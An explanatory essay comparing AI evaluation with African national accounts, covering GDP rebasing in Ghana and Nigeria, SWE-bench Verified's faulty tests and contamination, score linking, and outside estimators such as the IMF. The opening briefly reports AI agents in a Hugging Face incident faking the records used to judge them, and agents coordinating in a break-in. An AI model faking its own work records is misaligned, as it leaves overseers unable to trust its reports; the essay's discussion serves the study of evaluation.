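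AI agents are another, less familiar source of error. They now produce many of the records that developers use to judge them, and agents in the Hugging Face incident faked some of theirs. If a classifier treated faked records as accurate, OpenAI could count a failed task as a success even though no one at the company had lied.

The two problems need different remedies. Fines may deter a company from hiding a bad result, but they won't help it notice that its rating model gives scores that are too high. An auditor who only compares the published figure with the company's records would approve a number that was wrong in both. Interviewers in Africa avoided this problem by going to the children's homes, and the nearest equivalent in AI is to examine the finished work.

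### What would settle the size of the bias

For ordinary benchmarks, someone would have to choose developers' claims at random, before knowing which ones look suspicious. A tester would first run the same version of the model with the developer's exact settings. A gap too large to be chance would suggest an error, or that the developer had published its luckiest run. The tester would then use one standard set-up for every company, to show how much of each score depends on generous settings. If the gaps typically varied by about five points, 100 comparisons would be enough to estimate the average gap to within one point.

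A version of the measles test is possible for AI too. Developers put a few scores in their launch announcements and many more in their system cards. If outsiders matched the obscure scores but regularly fell short of the advertised ones, the difference would be a fair measure of how much the incentive to sell inflates the numbers. For dangerous abilities, where a developer may prefer a low score, testers would have to repeat the exercise on models without their filters and check whether they got higher scores than the developer reported.

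Martínez's method would be harder to copy because his data covered more than 180 countries, some of which became more or less free during the period, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models and they change their tests every few months. METR ran into a related difficulty even with access to Anthropic's internal data. Using Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, METR estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Rerunning Anthropic's older models and its competitors' on new, secret tasks would help show which explanation is right.

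## Do old tests still measure the right thing? Lessons from GDP rebasing

An honest, independent measurer can still be far off. On 5 November 2010, Ghana's statistical office announced that the country's economy was about 60% bigger than its own figures had shown. The earlier figures were too low because the office had been measuring the economy with a template from 1993.

AI tests go out of date in much the same way, only faster. A government that writes its own tests and runs them with its own staff has dealt with the problem of developers' incentives, but its tests will still go out of date.

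### How a sector goes missing

Statisticians can't survey every farm and shop each year. They measure the whole economy thoroughly in the base year, then carry the result forward with cheaper indicators, such as crop forecasts and tax receipts. In simplified form,

GDP in year t = V₁ × g₁ + V₂ × g₂ + … + Vₙ × gₙ,

where V is the value of a sector in the base year and g is its volume in year t divided by its volume in the base year.

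Suppose that a country's base-year surveys valued farming at 80 billion, industry at 60 billion and services at 30 billion. Since then, farming and industry have grown by a quarter and services by a third. The office adds 100, 75 and 40, and reports a GDP of 215 billion. (Prices in this example never change.)

In the meantime, companies have built a mobile phone network and opened thousands of private schools. Neither business existed in the base year, so V is zero for both, and multiplying it by their growth adds nothing to GDP, however much they expand. The office's staff may know what is missing. But according to World Politics Review's *Going Missing*, the base year also fixes the data sources and the proxies, so accountants may be unable to add a new source when one becomes available.

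New surveys then put farming at 110 billion, industry at 74 billion and services at 160 billion. GDP is now 344 billion, 60% more than before. The government still owes 86 billion, but that is now 25% of GDP instead of 40%. It still collects 43 billion in taxes, which is now 12.5% of GDP instead of 20%. A lender will conclude that the country is safer than it seemed, and a tax adviser will conclude that it is worse at collecting taxes.

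Raising the GDP estimate also lowers the growth rate for a given increase in output. An extra 10 billion is 4.7% of the old GDP but only 2.9% of the new one. For this reason, the economic historian Morten Jerven (2014) argued in *African growth miracle or statistical tragedy?* that many African economies were richer than their figures showed but growing more slowly.

### What Ghana and Nigeria had missed

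Ghana's statistical office began preparing a revision of its GDP figures in 2002 and finished in 2010. It replaced the 1993 base year with 2006, and its estimate of GDP for 2006 rose from 11.7 billion cedis to 18.7 billion. Most of the increase came from services. The old figures had no data on mobile phones and had missed much of the growth in private education. The Center for Global Development's *Ghana Says, Hey, Guess What?* (2010) pointed out that oil played no part, since production was still a month away.

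Nigeria followed on 6 April 2014, when its National Bureau of Statistics moved the base year from 1990 to 2010. The new estimate of 2013 GDP was 89% higher than the old one, and Nigeria overtook South Africa as Africa's largest economy. The 89% isn't directly comparable with Ghana's 60%, because Ghana's figure was for its new base year, while Nigeria's was a forecast for three years after its own.

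| | Ghana, 2010 | Nigeria, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Change of base year | 1993 to 2006 | 1990 to 2010 |
| Rise in GDP for the new base year | 60% | 59.5% |
| Rise for the latest year available | 75% (2010) | 89% (2013) |
| Share of the increase from services | 72% | 95% |
| Share from agriculture | 18% | 13% |
| Share from industry | 10% | −8% |

The two errors were almost identical when measured in the same way. In both countries, the gap between the old and new figures was wider in the latest year than in the base year. An official who learned in 2010 that Nigeria's GDP was 59.5% too low, and corrected later figures by that amount, would still have underestimated GDP in 2013 by a wide margin.

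The Nigerian bureau began by looking for businesses. The list of establishments from which it draws survey samples grew from 83,733 to 851,628, and the number of shops and traders on it grew from 16,583 to 502,085. The bureau also counted more kinds of activity. The number of information and communication businesses on the list fell, yet the estimated value of telecommunications and information services rose 19-fold. The bureau had previously counted only the turnover and costs of active phone lines, and it now included text messages, internet services and handsets, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Measuring Better*. Film and music, which had no entry in the old tables, came to 479 billion naira in 2010, almost 1% of the economy.

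By contrast, the oil and gas sector's estimated contribution to GDP fell by 42% when the bureau started taking the industry's costs from oil companies' annual reports. The bureau asked itself whether 20 years of figures had been inaccurate. Its answer, that the old series wasn't wrong and that it was now "measuring better", is generous to the old oil figures at least.

### New data or new weights?

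A change of base year usually combines two kinds of revision. *GDP Rebasing and Re-benchmarking* (2018), by Yemi Kale, who ran the Nigerian bureau, distinguishes rebasing in the narrow sense, which updates prices and weights, from re-benchmarking, which adds activities that the old figures left out. Neither country published a full breakdown of how much each contributed. But the 60% and 89% increases are in nominal GDP, which values each year's output at that year's own prices. New weights mainly affect growth after inflation, so they can't explain much of these increases.

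Ghana also adopted a newer edition of the international rules for national accounts, and Shantayanan Devarajan, then the World Bank's chief economist for Africa, named this as the main cause of the revision. Jerven thinks he was mistaken. When 15 European countries made the same change of rules, their GDP rose by an average of 2.9%. If the effect in Ghana was similar, the new rules account for about three of the 60 percentage points and new data account for most of the rest. Jerven couldn't see the material behind the 1993 estimates, so this is an inference, though a strong one.

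The distinction matters for AI because a government can easily reweight its old tests to make a new index, but finding out what those tests leave out is harder.

In both countries, the national statistics office did this work with substantial foreign help. *Ghana's New National Income Data Series* (Tribe and Huq, 2019) describes the IMF and the World Bank as central to Ghana's revisions, both as advisers and as a source of pressure to finish on time. In Nigeria, the IMF gave technical assistance under a British programme, while the World Bank and the African Development Bank sponsored two foreign consultants. *Measuring Better* (Kale, 2014) reports that the bureau reviewed the results before publication with four economics professors and a joint mission from the three institutions. Bloggers later reported, wrongly, that the IMF had endorsed the numbers.

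### What a new figure changes

Ghana's new figures raised its GDP per person for 2009 from $659 to $1,109. The World Bank classed countries below $1,005 a year on a closely related measure as low-income, and Ghana soon joined its list of new middle-income countries, according to the Center for Global Development's *How 28 poor countries escaped poverty trap*. Moss and Majerowicz explain in *No Longer Poor* that the revision, together with rapid growth, put Ghana above the income limit for the World Bank's cheapest loans.

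Rebasing also made Ghana's government look worse at collecting tax. The IMF (2015) reports that the country's tax revenue was less than 14% of GDP in 2010, below the 20% average for countries in its new income group. The same revenue would have been about 24% of the old GDP estimate.

When Nigeria revised its GDP, its public debt for 2012 fell from 19% of GDP to 11%. The IMF had put tax revenue at 20% of GDP, in the middle of the range for low-income countries, and a revision of this size would lower that to about 11%. But Jerven (2016) reports in *Data and Statistics at the IMF* that Nigerian officials expected little effect on their borrowing, because they planned it by comparing debt payments with government revenue, which doesn't involve GDP.

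AI policymakers face a similar choice. If a rule applies when a model scores 70% on some index, its meaning will change whenever someone revises the index. Tying the rule to a specific ability, such as breaking into a specified kind of network without help, will make it last longer, even if testers keep changing the networks they use to check.

### The five-year rule

The IMF advises countries to use a base year no more than five years old, and the UN Statistical Commission recommends a new one every five years. Few African countries met this standard, after many governments had neglected their statistical offices for a long time. Of the 37 sub-Saharan countries on which Jerven collected information in 2011, six met it and seven had base years more than two decades old. When the IMF surveyed 45 countries in 2013, four met it and 28 had base years more than ten years old.

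The African Development Bank ran its own survey the same year and found that nine of 34 countries met the rule. Part of the difference arose because the bank included North Africa, but the bank and the IMF also disagreed about individual countries. The bank listed São Tomé and Príncipe's base year as 2007 or later, whereas the IMF listed it as 1996. Jerven, in *The Dismal State of Numbers for Economic Governance in Africa*, calls the discrepancy disturbing. It meant that users of the figures couldn't reliably find out how old a country's base year was, let alone how inaccurate it had made the GDP figures.

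The age of a base year is a poor guide to the size of the error. Kale listed 24 earlier revisions in Africa and Latin America. Niger's base year was 19 years older than its replacement, and its GDP rose by 2.5%. The Democratic Republic of Congo's was only five years older, and its GDP rose by 66%. GDP fell in eight of the 24 countries, including Guatemala, where it fell by 11% after a 43-year gap between base years. So a user can't correct an old figure by adding a few per cent for each year, and somebody has to do the surveys.

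One revision isn't enough to keep GDP estimates accurate, either. In 2018, Ghana moved its base year to 2013, and estimated GDP rose by roughly another 30%, to about twice what the pre-2010 series would have shown. This time the old estimate for services was nearly right, and the largest gap was in industry. The new estimate for manufacturing was about 350% higher, even though the 2010 revision had already almost doubled it.

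Nigeria planned its next rebasing for 2016 but did not publish it until July 2025, with a base year of 2019. allAfrica's *Nigeria* puts the new GDP estimate for 2019 more than 41% above the old one, and Oluka's *NBS Factsheet* (2025) puts the 2024 estimate 35.4% higher. The National Bureau of Statistics had added digital businesses, pension fund administrators, small refineries and households that employ domestic staff. It had also tried to count nomadic cattle herders, an official explained in Africa Check's *Nigeria rebases its economy again* (2025). Pulse Nigeria's *GDP Rankings* (2025) puts the informal sector at 42.5% of the economy.

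By then the new base year was six years old, so Nigeria was already outside the five-year rule on the day it published.

### How AI tests wear out

A collection of AI tasks also has a base year, in effect, because it reflects what its writers thought models could do, and what worried them, at the time. A collection written for chatbots in 2023 would probably have no task in which hundreds of agents leave messages for one another and work together, as agents did in the Hugging Face break-in. Models could become very good at this without scoring any higher, much as Ghana's mobile phone use could grow without being properly counted under the old GDP base year.

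A test can also measure ability poorly on the tasks it does contain. It becomes saturated when the best models solve nearly everything, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on AISI's hardest simulated network. It becomes contaminated when models have seen the tasks or answers in training, usually because both are on the internet. Its scoring can be faulty, so correct answers fail or wrong ones pass.

All of these problems affected SWE-bench Verified, for some time the best-known test of coding ability. It consists of 500 real coding problems from open-source projects. A model receives the code and a description of the fault, then writes a repair, and automatic tests check whether the repair works. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, after software developers had reviewed an older collection and removed problems that were unclear or unfairly graded.

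In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to stop too. The best score had risen only from about 75% to 81% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark itself. Its reviewers examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved reliably and found serious faults in 59% of them. Some of the automatic tests required a detail that the description never mentioned, such as a function with a particular name. Others checked for features nobody had requested. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tried could reproduce the original repair or specific details of the wording for some problems, which indicated that the models had been exposed to them before. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark lists the same two reasons for OpenAI's decision.

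The audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%, were faulty. A model that could repair any software but had never seen the answers might therefore score only about 84%, while one that remembered the answers could score higher because it would know the name of the function that the description left out. The best models scored 81%, so better repair skills could add little, and further gains were increasingly likely to come from remembered answers.

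Leaked answers raise scores and faulty marking lowers them, so if the two roughly cancel, the result looks believable and nobody investigates. A government that ran SWE-bench Verified independently of developers, on its own computers and with its own staff, would have got the same misleading score as everybody else. In this case, a developer found the faults.

The test was abandoned 18 months after it was published, so a five-year rule would be useless for AI, and even a yearly one might be too slow. AISI's hardest network was outdated by about the time the first strong models had been run on it. Replacing a test when scores reach a set level makes more sense than replacing it on a set date. If testers start writing a harder test when the best model solves half the tasks, they have some chance of finishing before any model solves them all.

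### Joining old results to new ones

Ministers want to know whether models have improved since last year, but a new test makes this hard to judge because last year's scores came from a different one. Statisticians have the same problem with GDP.

Tribe and Huq conclude that no easy ratio would have converted Ghana's old GDP figures into new ones, because the revision affected each sector differently. The new figure for 2006 was 1.6 times the old one, but multiplying every earlier figure by 1.6 would also assume that the statistics office had missed the same share of the economy in 1993 as in 2006, which is hard to believe for industries such as mobile phones.

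Leaving the two series unadjusted is worse. The World Bank's database joined Ghana's old figures up to 2005 to the new ones from 2006, which produced a sudden acceleration that wasn't in the old series. Nigeria's National Bureau of Statistics warned users about such comparisons in *A Note on GDP Rebasing / Re-benchmarking Exercise* (2014). It had moved some firms that process farm produce from agriculture to manufacturing, for example, so farming could appear to slow down when only the labels had changed. The bureau began re-estimating the earlier years sector by sector, which is slow when some of the sectors didn't exist then and others left few records.

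Unlike statisticians, AI testers can give the new test to the old models. Suppose the first model from Larch, the invented developer, solves 80 of 100 old tasks but only 20 of 100 new ones. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the old test and 1 to 4 on the new one, so the new test is harder by a factor of 16. Larch's next two models take only the new test, and the tester multiplies their odds by 16 to work out what they would have scored on the old one.

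| Larch's model | New test | Odds on the new test | Odds on the old test | Old test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 1 to 4 | 4 to 1 | 80% (measured) |
| Second | 50% | 1 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 94% (estimated) |
| Third | 80% | 4 to 1 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% (estimated) |

All three models are now on one scale, and the table also shows the effect of saturation. The third model is as far ahead of the second as the second is of the first, since the odds of completing a task quadruple at each step. The third model's lead over the second is 30 tasks in 100 on the new test, but it would be only four or five on the old test, which could easily be luck.

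The item response theory that CAISI uses is a fuller version of this calculation, for many models and tests at once.

The link is accurate only if memorised answers didn't inflate the first model's score on the old test. Suppose that model had memorised some answers and would otherwise have solved only 67 tasks, which is odds of about 2 to 1. The new test would then be harder by a factor of 8, not 16, and the tester would have mistakenly doubled every later model's odds. Contamination in one old test can therefore distort a series long after testers stop using it.

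The first model also has to get a middling score on both tests. If it solved none of the new tasks, the tester would know only that they were much harder. The model also needs the same tools, time and computing power for both tests.

Linking assumes that both tests measure the same ability, and this is the assumption most likely to be wrong. In AISI's results, DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged at least two months further behind on a simulated network than on separate hacking tasks. If AISI had replaced the separate tasks with the network and linked the two through older closed models, DeepSeek's model would have seemed to fall further behind without having changed. A tester can reduce this risk by using several older models from different companies as links. If they give very different factors, the two tests probably measure different things, and it is better to start a new series than to publish a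 smooth line.

### Where the comparison with GDP fails

Rebasing mostly corrects the level of GDP. Ghana's old figures were far too low, but they still rose from year to year, and an economist could use them to roughly compare one year with another. A saturated test doesn't allow even a rough comparison between two models that both complete every task. No later adjustment can show which is better, because their scores are identical.

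Publishing an AI test also helps to ruin it, because developers train models on whatever they can find, including tests. A statistical office can publish its methods in detail without this problem, because traders in Lagos don't prepare for the bureau's surveys and the economy doesn't change to match the base year.

AI testers' one advantage is that they can rerun old models, but only while someone keeps those models. Anyone who downloaded an open-weight model can keep it indefinitely, whereas the developer of a closed model decides how long it stays available.

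### Who should hold the tests?

If governments do the testing, they should write the tests and keep them secret, because secrecy is the best protection against contamination. But secrecy also keeps out people who would notice faulty scoring. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because it could read the tests, and no outsider could do that with a classified set. AISI and CAISI could partly make up for this by checking each other's tasks and especially by reading failed attempts, since a correct answer marked wrong lowers the score just as a real failure does. They would also have to pay for new tests continually. Nigeria's missed date of 2016 shows how easily a government can put off an update, even after announcing it.

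Under the auditing view, developers would keep writing most of the tests, and auditors would check whether they were still fit for use. An auditor would ask when Larch last changed each test and what its best model scores. To find out whether the tasks had leaked, the auditor would have to search the training data, which Brundage and colleagues would make available only from their third level of audit. Larch shouldn't decide when to retire a test, because a company has little reason to replace a test of dangerous abilities that leaves out whatever its new model has just learned to do. A regulator or a standards body could set the score at which a developer must bring in a harder test, and require the developer to run both for a while so that others can link the two sets of scores.

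Outsiders who work without developers' help face the hardest choice. Publishing their tests lets anyone check the scoring but leaks the answers, and even if they keep the tests private, the developer of a closed model can read the questions sent to it. Their best option is probably to keep writing new tasks from recent material, such as software bugs discovered after a model's training ended, and to publish old tasks as they retire them. They are well placed to link scores on old and new tests because they can run the same tests on every company's models. But they need to run each new test on older models before the companies withdraw them, and they may get little notice.

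## Are numbers made by outsiders more reliable? Lessons from national accounts

When a government doubts a developer's figure, it can ask an outsider to produce one. Outsiders have been doing this for African countries' economic figures for more than 80 years. British economists compiled some of the continent's first national accounts, and IMF and World Bank economists have since made their own estimates where official figures were missing or hard to believe. These outsiders usually had less reason than the country's government to want a particular answer, but they also knew less about the country, rarely stayed long and often had to start from the government's own records.

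### Northern Rhodesia, measured from London

In October 1941, a research institute in London set out to test whether Britain's new method of measuring its wartime economy would work in the colonies. It gave the job to Phyllis Deane, a 23-year-old graduate. Messac's *What is an economy?* describes how she began with Northern Rhodesia (now Zambia) and Nyasaland (now Malawi), working from a desk in London.

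The British method separately totals what people earn, what industries produce, and what people spend or save. The three totals should match, so a mismatch reveals a mistake. This check worked badly in Northern Rhodesia because all three totals relied on the same unreliable population figures. The last census, in 1931, had not counted Africans, who made up over 99% of the population. Officials estimated their number by counting adult men for the poll tax and multiplying by a fixed number, and the men had good reason to avoid being counted. An expert on colonial populations thought such figures could easily be wrong by 20% or more. Deane (1946) explains in *Measuring National Income in Colonial Territories* that she used them to estimate Africans' incomes, crops and consumption. If the population figure was 20% too high, all three estimates would be too high and still agree with one another.

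Village production was also hard to value because most villagers ate what they grew, so it had no price. In Deane's example, a village grows 750,000 pounds of maize and sells 50,000. The sale price is a poor guide to the value of the rest, since the villagers could hardly have sold it all at that price. She tried subtracting the cost of transport from the price in the nearest large market. But a ton of maize sold for 840 pence and cost 11 pence a mile to move, so maize grown 80 miles away would have had a negative value. For remote areas she used a "customary price" reported by people who knew the territory.

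Deane also had to estimate harvests from verbal descriptions. Agricultural officers described each harvest as "good" or "normal" but seldom measured it, so she took a good maize crop to mean 600–800 pounds an acre and a normal one 500–600.

Women did most of the routine farm work, and they also ground corn, cooked and collected firewood without pay. Deane counted the farming, and she counted the grinding because she could value corn as meal. She left out cooking and collecting firewood because she couldn't tell how long they took, though she admitted that this was illogical.

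Deane's total depended even more on whose income she counted. Foreign companies ran the mines and railways and sent large profits abroad. Northern Rhodesia's income for 1938 was £7.63 million without those companies and £13.02 million with them, or 71% more. She published both totals because the smaller one shows what residents earned, while the larger one includes the foreign profits that were the government's main source of revenue.

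Deane put the margin of error in the smaller total at about 15%, or £1.1 million, which is about as much as her estimate for everything villagers produced for their own use. She thought the picture was wrong in detail but right in outline, and the first comments from people in the colony supported this.

In 1946 and 1947, Deane spent 18 months in the two African colonies and surveyed villages herself. Her next accounts, published in 1953, included firewood and the beer that villagers brewed as a sideline. She still doubted that these estimates were accurate, but after her fieldwork she was sure that the activities were too important to leave out.

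The United Nations published its first standard for national accounts in the same year, and it excluded much of this home brewing and craft work. Richard Stone, one of Deane's advisers, oversaw the standard. He and his colleagues wanted figures that were comparable between countries, which requires every country to apply the same rule, even if it fits some of them badly.

### Was firewood part of Nigeria's economy?

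British economists also produced Nigeria's first full national accounts. In 1950 the Colonial Office appointed Alan Prest and Ian Stewart to estimate the colony's national income, and they published their results in 1953. Later in the decade, Pius Okigbo, a Nigerian economist, and E. F. Jackson led a team that reworked the figures and extended them to 1957. Policymakers relied on the new accounts for most of Nigeria's first decade of independence, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *National Accounts Statistics*.

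The two teams disagreed about what counts as production. Prest and Stewart included firewood that families collected for themselves, valuing it at £20 million, and the work of preparing and cooking home-grown food. Jackson and Okigbo treated these as free because nobody paid to produce them. *Determinants of Projected Level of Demand, Supply, and Imports of Farm Products* (Stewart, Ogley and Wright, 1962) compares the two sets of figures for 1950. These are some of the rows, in millions of pounds.

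| | Prest and Stewart | Jackson and Okigbo |
|---|---|---|
| Farming, forestry and fishing | 407.6 | 337.4 |
| Marketing boards | not listed separately | 35.5 |
| Building and civil engineering | 41.6 | 8.1 |
| Services within households | 4.0 | not counted |
| Total GDP | 596.7 | 525.7 |

The choice also affects measured growth. Suppose a village grows £100 worth of corn, and the women do £20 worth of work pounding it for their families. Prest and Stewart would record £120, and Jackson and Okigbo would record £100. Then a mill opens, hires the women to do the same pounding and sells the meal to their families. Prest and Stewart would still record £120, but Jackson and Okigbo's figure would rise from £100 to £120, showing 20% growth even though the village eats the same food as before.

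For the whole country, the effect was probably much smaller. Jackson and Okigbo's figures show growth of 34% after inflation between 1950 and 1957. If the extra £71 million in the earlier estimate had not grown at all, the wider measure would have grown by about 30%.

Definitions account for only part of the £71 million. According to Stewart and colleagues, Jackson and Okigbo's figure for building was too low by any definition because it left out construction with traditional African materials. Having a Nigerian lead the team evidently didn't prevent this. Stewart was judging a rival's work and preferred his own definition, but he used Jackson and Okigbo's figures for his forecasts because they covered eight years in a row. He and Prest had produced accounts for a single year, and for seven years afterwards nobody made a real effort to update them.

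### When IMF staff don't believe the official figure

The IMF doesn't compile national accounts for its members, but its economists need GDP figures to give advice and design loans. They discuss the official numbers with the government on regular visits. If numbers are missing or seem implausible, they may calculate a staff estimate to use instead.

In 2012, IMF staff cut the Ethiopian government's growth figures from 10.6% to 8.0% for 2009/10 and from 11.4% to 7.5% for 2010/11, according to Jerven's 2016 study for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office. Over the two years together, the economy grew by 23% on the government's figures and 16% on the IMF's.

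The staff used growth accounting, which divides growth into three parts:

growth in output = contribution of extra capital + contribution of extra workers + growth in productivity.

Economists can estimate the contributions of capital and workers from investment and employment data, and productivity is whatever growth remains. To take invented figures, if capital contributed 4 points and workers 2, official growth of 11.4% would leave 5.4 points for productivity. An economist who thought 1.5 points more realistic would put growth at 7.5%. Ethiopia's official figures did imply productivity gains that the staff found implausible. This is a good reason to doubt the official figures, but the replacement depends on what the economist considers plausible, and the investment and employment data usually come from the same government.

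In 2013 the IMF staff returned to using the official figures for past years, with a note that these might overstate growth. They had consulted the IMF's Statistics Department and wanted to treat Ethiopia like other countries with weak accounts. Jerven does not suggest that the government had pressed them to change or that new evidence had removed their doubts. A reader who saw only the tables in the two reports might have concluded that Ethiopia's past growth had improved.

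Such changes are easy to miss because people call several things "IMF data". The Statistics Department republishes what governments send it. The economists who visit countries keep their own figures, which go into the country reports and the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. When Jerven compared growth rates for low-income countries in the country reports and the Statistics Department's database, 30% of the pairs differed by more than a tenth. He could compare the two sources for only about 40% of the countries, because the rest of the data were missing.

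The country reports and the *World Economic Outlook* agreed more often, but this doesn't make either more credible, because one gets its figures from the other. The World Bank also draws on the IMF's country reports for its databases. A growth rate that appears in three international publications might therefore come from a single economist's estimate.

### Liberia's search for a figure of its own

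A team from Northwestern University in the United States compiled Liberia's first GDP series in 1962, and the Liberian planning department later "adjusted" it. The inverted commas are from *Description of Sources and Methods Used in Liberian National Accounts* (2024), in which Liberia's statistics office, LISGIS, recounts this history. By the 1980s Liberia was publishing estimates every year, but the annual estimates stopped with the civil war that began in 1989.

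After the first round of fighting, IMF staff filled the gap with provisional estimates, which they prepared with the government from data on crops and exports. The estimates, which appear in the IMF's *Liberia* (2000), showed a very large fall in output during the war and a strong initial recovery. Crops and exports are among the easier things to track in a damaged country, but data on them reveal little about market traders, builders or repair shops. The estimates were still more useful than none, as long as readers remembered which data they were based on.

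Liberia then tried several times to replace such estimates. LISGIS counted the country's businesses in 2007 and surveyed them in 2009, but never published the resulting accounts. In 2012 it tried again with the IMF's support, using 2010 as the base year. It didn't publish those accounts either, and it doesn't explain why.

New surveys of firms and households raised the estimate of Liberia's GDP for 2016 from $2.1 billion to $3.3 billion, an increase of 56%, according to the IMF's *Liberia 2018 Article IV Consultation* (2018). The same public debt was now 18.3% of GDP instead of 28.6%. IMF staff adopted the new GDP figure, although the report warned that Liberia's data had serious shortcomings. They had not yet changed their estimate of growth for 2016, which remained −1.6%.

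On 8 January 2026, Liberia's statistics office published a revised annual series for 2010 to 2024 and quarterly figures up to the third quarter of 2025 (LISGIS, 2026). This was not the first version, but the country now had a long and current national series that anyone could consult.

LISGIS also published *Revision Notes* explaining what it had changed. According to the notes, the livestock figures for 2023 and 2024 had been projections, and the office replaced them with real data from the agriculture ministry. It also corrected the weight of imported cement, which it uses to estimate construction, and stopped counting scholarships and debt repayments as part of the output of public administration. The notes don't give the effect of each change on GDP, so a user can't tell which correction moved the total most.

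Liberia's experience shows how long a stopgap can last, though it doesn't mean the IMF's early estimates were bad. The outsiders could produce a figure from a few indicators, but the big correction had to wait until people had visited Liberian businesses and homes.

### What a second figure can reveal

Outsiders' figures would closely match official ones if they were mostly copies, and would often differ if they were fully independent. *Comparability of Africa's GDP Statistics Among National and International Outlets*, published by the UN Economic Commission for Africa in June 2026, measured how much the figures differed. It compared GDP figures from national statistical offices with those from the IMF, the World Bank and the UN's statistics division, for 54 countries from 2010 to 2024.

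For two figures A and B, it calculated

gap = 100 × (difference between A and B) ÷ (average of A and B).

The formula treats neither figure as the correct one. If one source puts GDP at $100 billion and another at $97 billion, the gap is about 3%. In a post about the findings on UNECA's blog, Makana and Dombaxi point out that such a gap would turn a debt of 60% of GDP into one of 61.9%.

UNECA made 1,619 comparisons between national and international figures in local currency, and the gap was at least 3% in 33.5% of them. That share was lowest for comparisons with World Bank figures (30.2%) and highest for those with figures from the UN's statistics division (36.9%). In Nigeria, the gap was at least 3% in 35 of 45 possible comparisons. The comparisons are not independent, because they involve only 542 national figures, most of them compared with three international ones. For another 268 combinations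 of country and year, UNECA's data had no national figure, so an outsider's number was the only one available.

A gap between organisations' figures doesn't show whose are wrong. One organisation may not yet have picked up a country's latest revision, or it may have used its own method to extend a revised series backwards. Some gaps are probably mistakes about units. In nine countries where large gaps kept recurring, the gaps averaged 52.6%. When a gap is very large, UNECA suggests checking whether someone has mixed up old and new currency. UNECA had the same problem with one of its own dollar calculations for Sierra Leone, which produced an unexplained difference of $6.3 trillion. It told readers to ignore the result until someone had checked the inputs.

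UNECA also tried to explain why international organisations' GDP figures differ. It calculated how much of the gap in dollar GDP came from differences in the organisations' local-currency GDP figures and exchange rates. On average, these two inputs explained about 67% of the gap between the World Bank and the UN, but only 43% of the gap between the IMF and the UN. So even a specialist with both organisations' published inputs couldn't explain most of the gap between the IMF and the UN.

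Nigeria's statistical office created a similar puzzle without any outsiders involved. It published accounts for 1981–87 and later replaced them with accounts for 1981–90. The two editions give identical descriptions of sources and methods for large-scale manufacturing, rail transport, construction and distribution, but many of the figures for these sectors are very different. A published description of methods is of little use if it is too general to show why the figures changed.

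### How strictly does the IMF judge?

The IMF also judges other people's numbers, which is closer to what an AI auditor does. Jerven found that the IMF's strictest procedure, a detailed review of a country's statistical system, had almost disappeared by 2016. IMF staff visited the country and scored its system on 50 points. The IMF did 12 to 16 of these reviews a year between 2003 and 2006, then cut its staff. No low-income country had been reviewed since 2009, and only 22 of 74 had ever been reviewed. By the time Jerven wrote, the IMF had suspended the reviews. At their last pace, reviewing every member would have taken more than a century.

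The reviews were thorough but narrower than most users would have liked. They assessed whether an office had suitable laws, staff and methods, but not whether its growth figures were too high.

The IMF's regular country reports still graded the data A for adequate, B for broadly adequate or C for serious shortcomings. Of the 74 low-income countries, two had an A, 58 had a B and 13 had a C, while Somalia had no rating. Some B countries had bad data by other measures. The lowest-scoring one got 38 out of 100 on a World Bank index of statistical capacity, lower than all but one of the C countries.

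The IMF's own 2012 review gives better evidence of leniency. It found that 58% of the people leading IMF country visits reported important deficiencies in the data, but only 12% of countries got a C rating. Jerven thinks incentives explain much of this gap. A C could annoy the government and alarm investors. It also cast doubt on the rest of the report and obliged staff to recommend improvements and follow them up.

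Part of the gap may have a more innocent explanation, because the rating measured whether the data were good enough for discussing policy, and an economist who knows that the GDP figure is too low can allow for it. Staff could also be blunt, as they were when they warned about Liberia's data. But an outside reader could learn very little from a B, since it was given to both decent statistics and some of the worst.

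How a checker words the question also matters. In 2013, UNECA and its partners asked African statistical offices whether they followed the 1993 edition of the international rules or a newer one, and all but two said yes. When the African Development Bank asked the same countries whether they applied five features of those rules that often cause difficulty, only two could confirm that they did.

Nigeria's large GDP revision in 2014 shows how the public can mistake an outside checker's involvement for approval. IMF experts had helped with the work, but when the results were ready in April, the IMF's Statistics Department considered them incomplete because a table reconciling supply and demand was unfinished. It recommended waiting and stressed that the IMF had no authority to endorse or reject a country's GDP. Nigerian officials worried that more delay would damage the statistical office's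 credibility. The agencies advising them, including the IMF, sympathised, and the office published the results.

The head of the IMF's visiting team then told reporters in Abuja that the IMF "wholeheartedly" endorsed Nigeria's efforts to improve its statistics. Online, this became a claim that the IMF had endorsed the numbers themselves. No one had lied, but the public ended up believing nearly the opposite of what the Statistics Department had advised.

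Checkers can also miss a problem because they rely on the same records as everyone else. Senegal's new president commissioned an audit after taking office in 2024, and it raised the estimate of public debt from 74.4% of GDP to nearly 100%. The 2023 deficit was about twice what the previous government had reported. The IMF had visited repeatedly before the audit, but Makana and Dombaxi cite an independent assessment that it missed opportunities over five years to notice the problem in several different sets of accounts.

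### What carries over to AI testers

An AI institute that runs a model itself depends less on the developer's data than the IMF does on a government's. Lessons from national accounts therefore apply better to outside reviews of developers' logs, staff surveys and internal productivity figures than to such tests. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 is one such review.

Direct tests also share an input, because the developer supplies the model. If Larch, the invented developer, lends the same version to three institutes and they get similar scores, they have checked one another's methods but not whether Larch sells that version. Deane's three totals couldn't reveal a bad population figure for the same reason.

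An institute could test for this fairly cheaply. Before the release, it would run 400 coding and mathematics problems, which filters rarely block, on the version Larch supplied. Afterwards, it would run the same problems on the public product with the same settings. If the model solves about half of them, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than seven percentage points, so the institute should ask Larch what changed if it finds one. A smaller gap wouldn't prove that the versions were identical, especially in how they handle dangerous requests.

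It is harder to establish whether government institutes soften their findings to keep access. METR's investigators admitted to some pressure to do so in their work on OpenAI, but METR is a nonprofit. AISI and CAISI also depend on developers' consent, so they have a similar reason to be tactful, but that isn't evidence that they have softened their findings.

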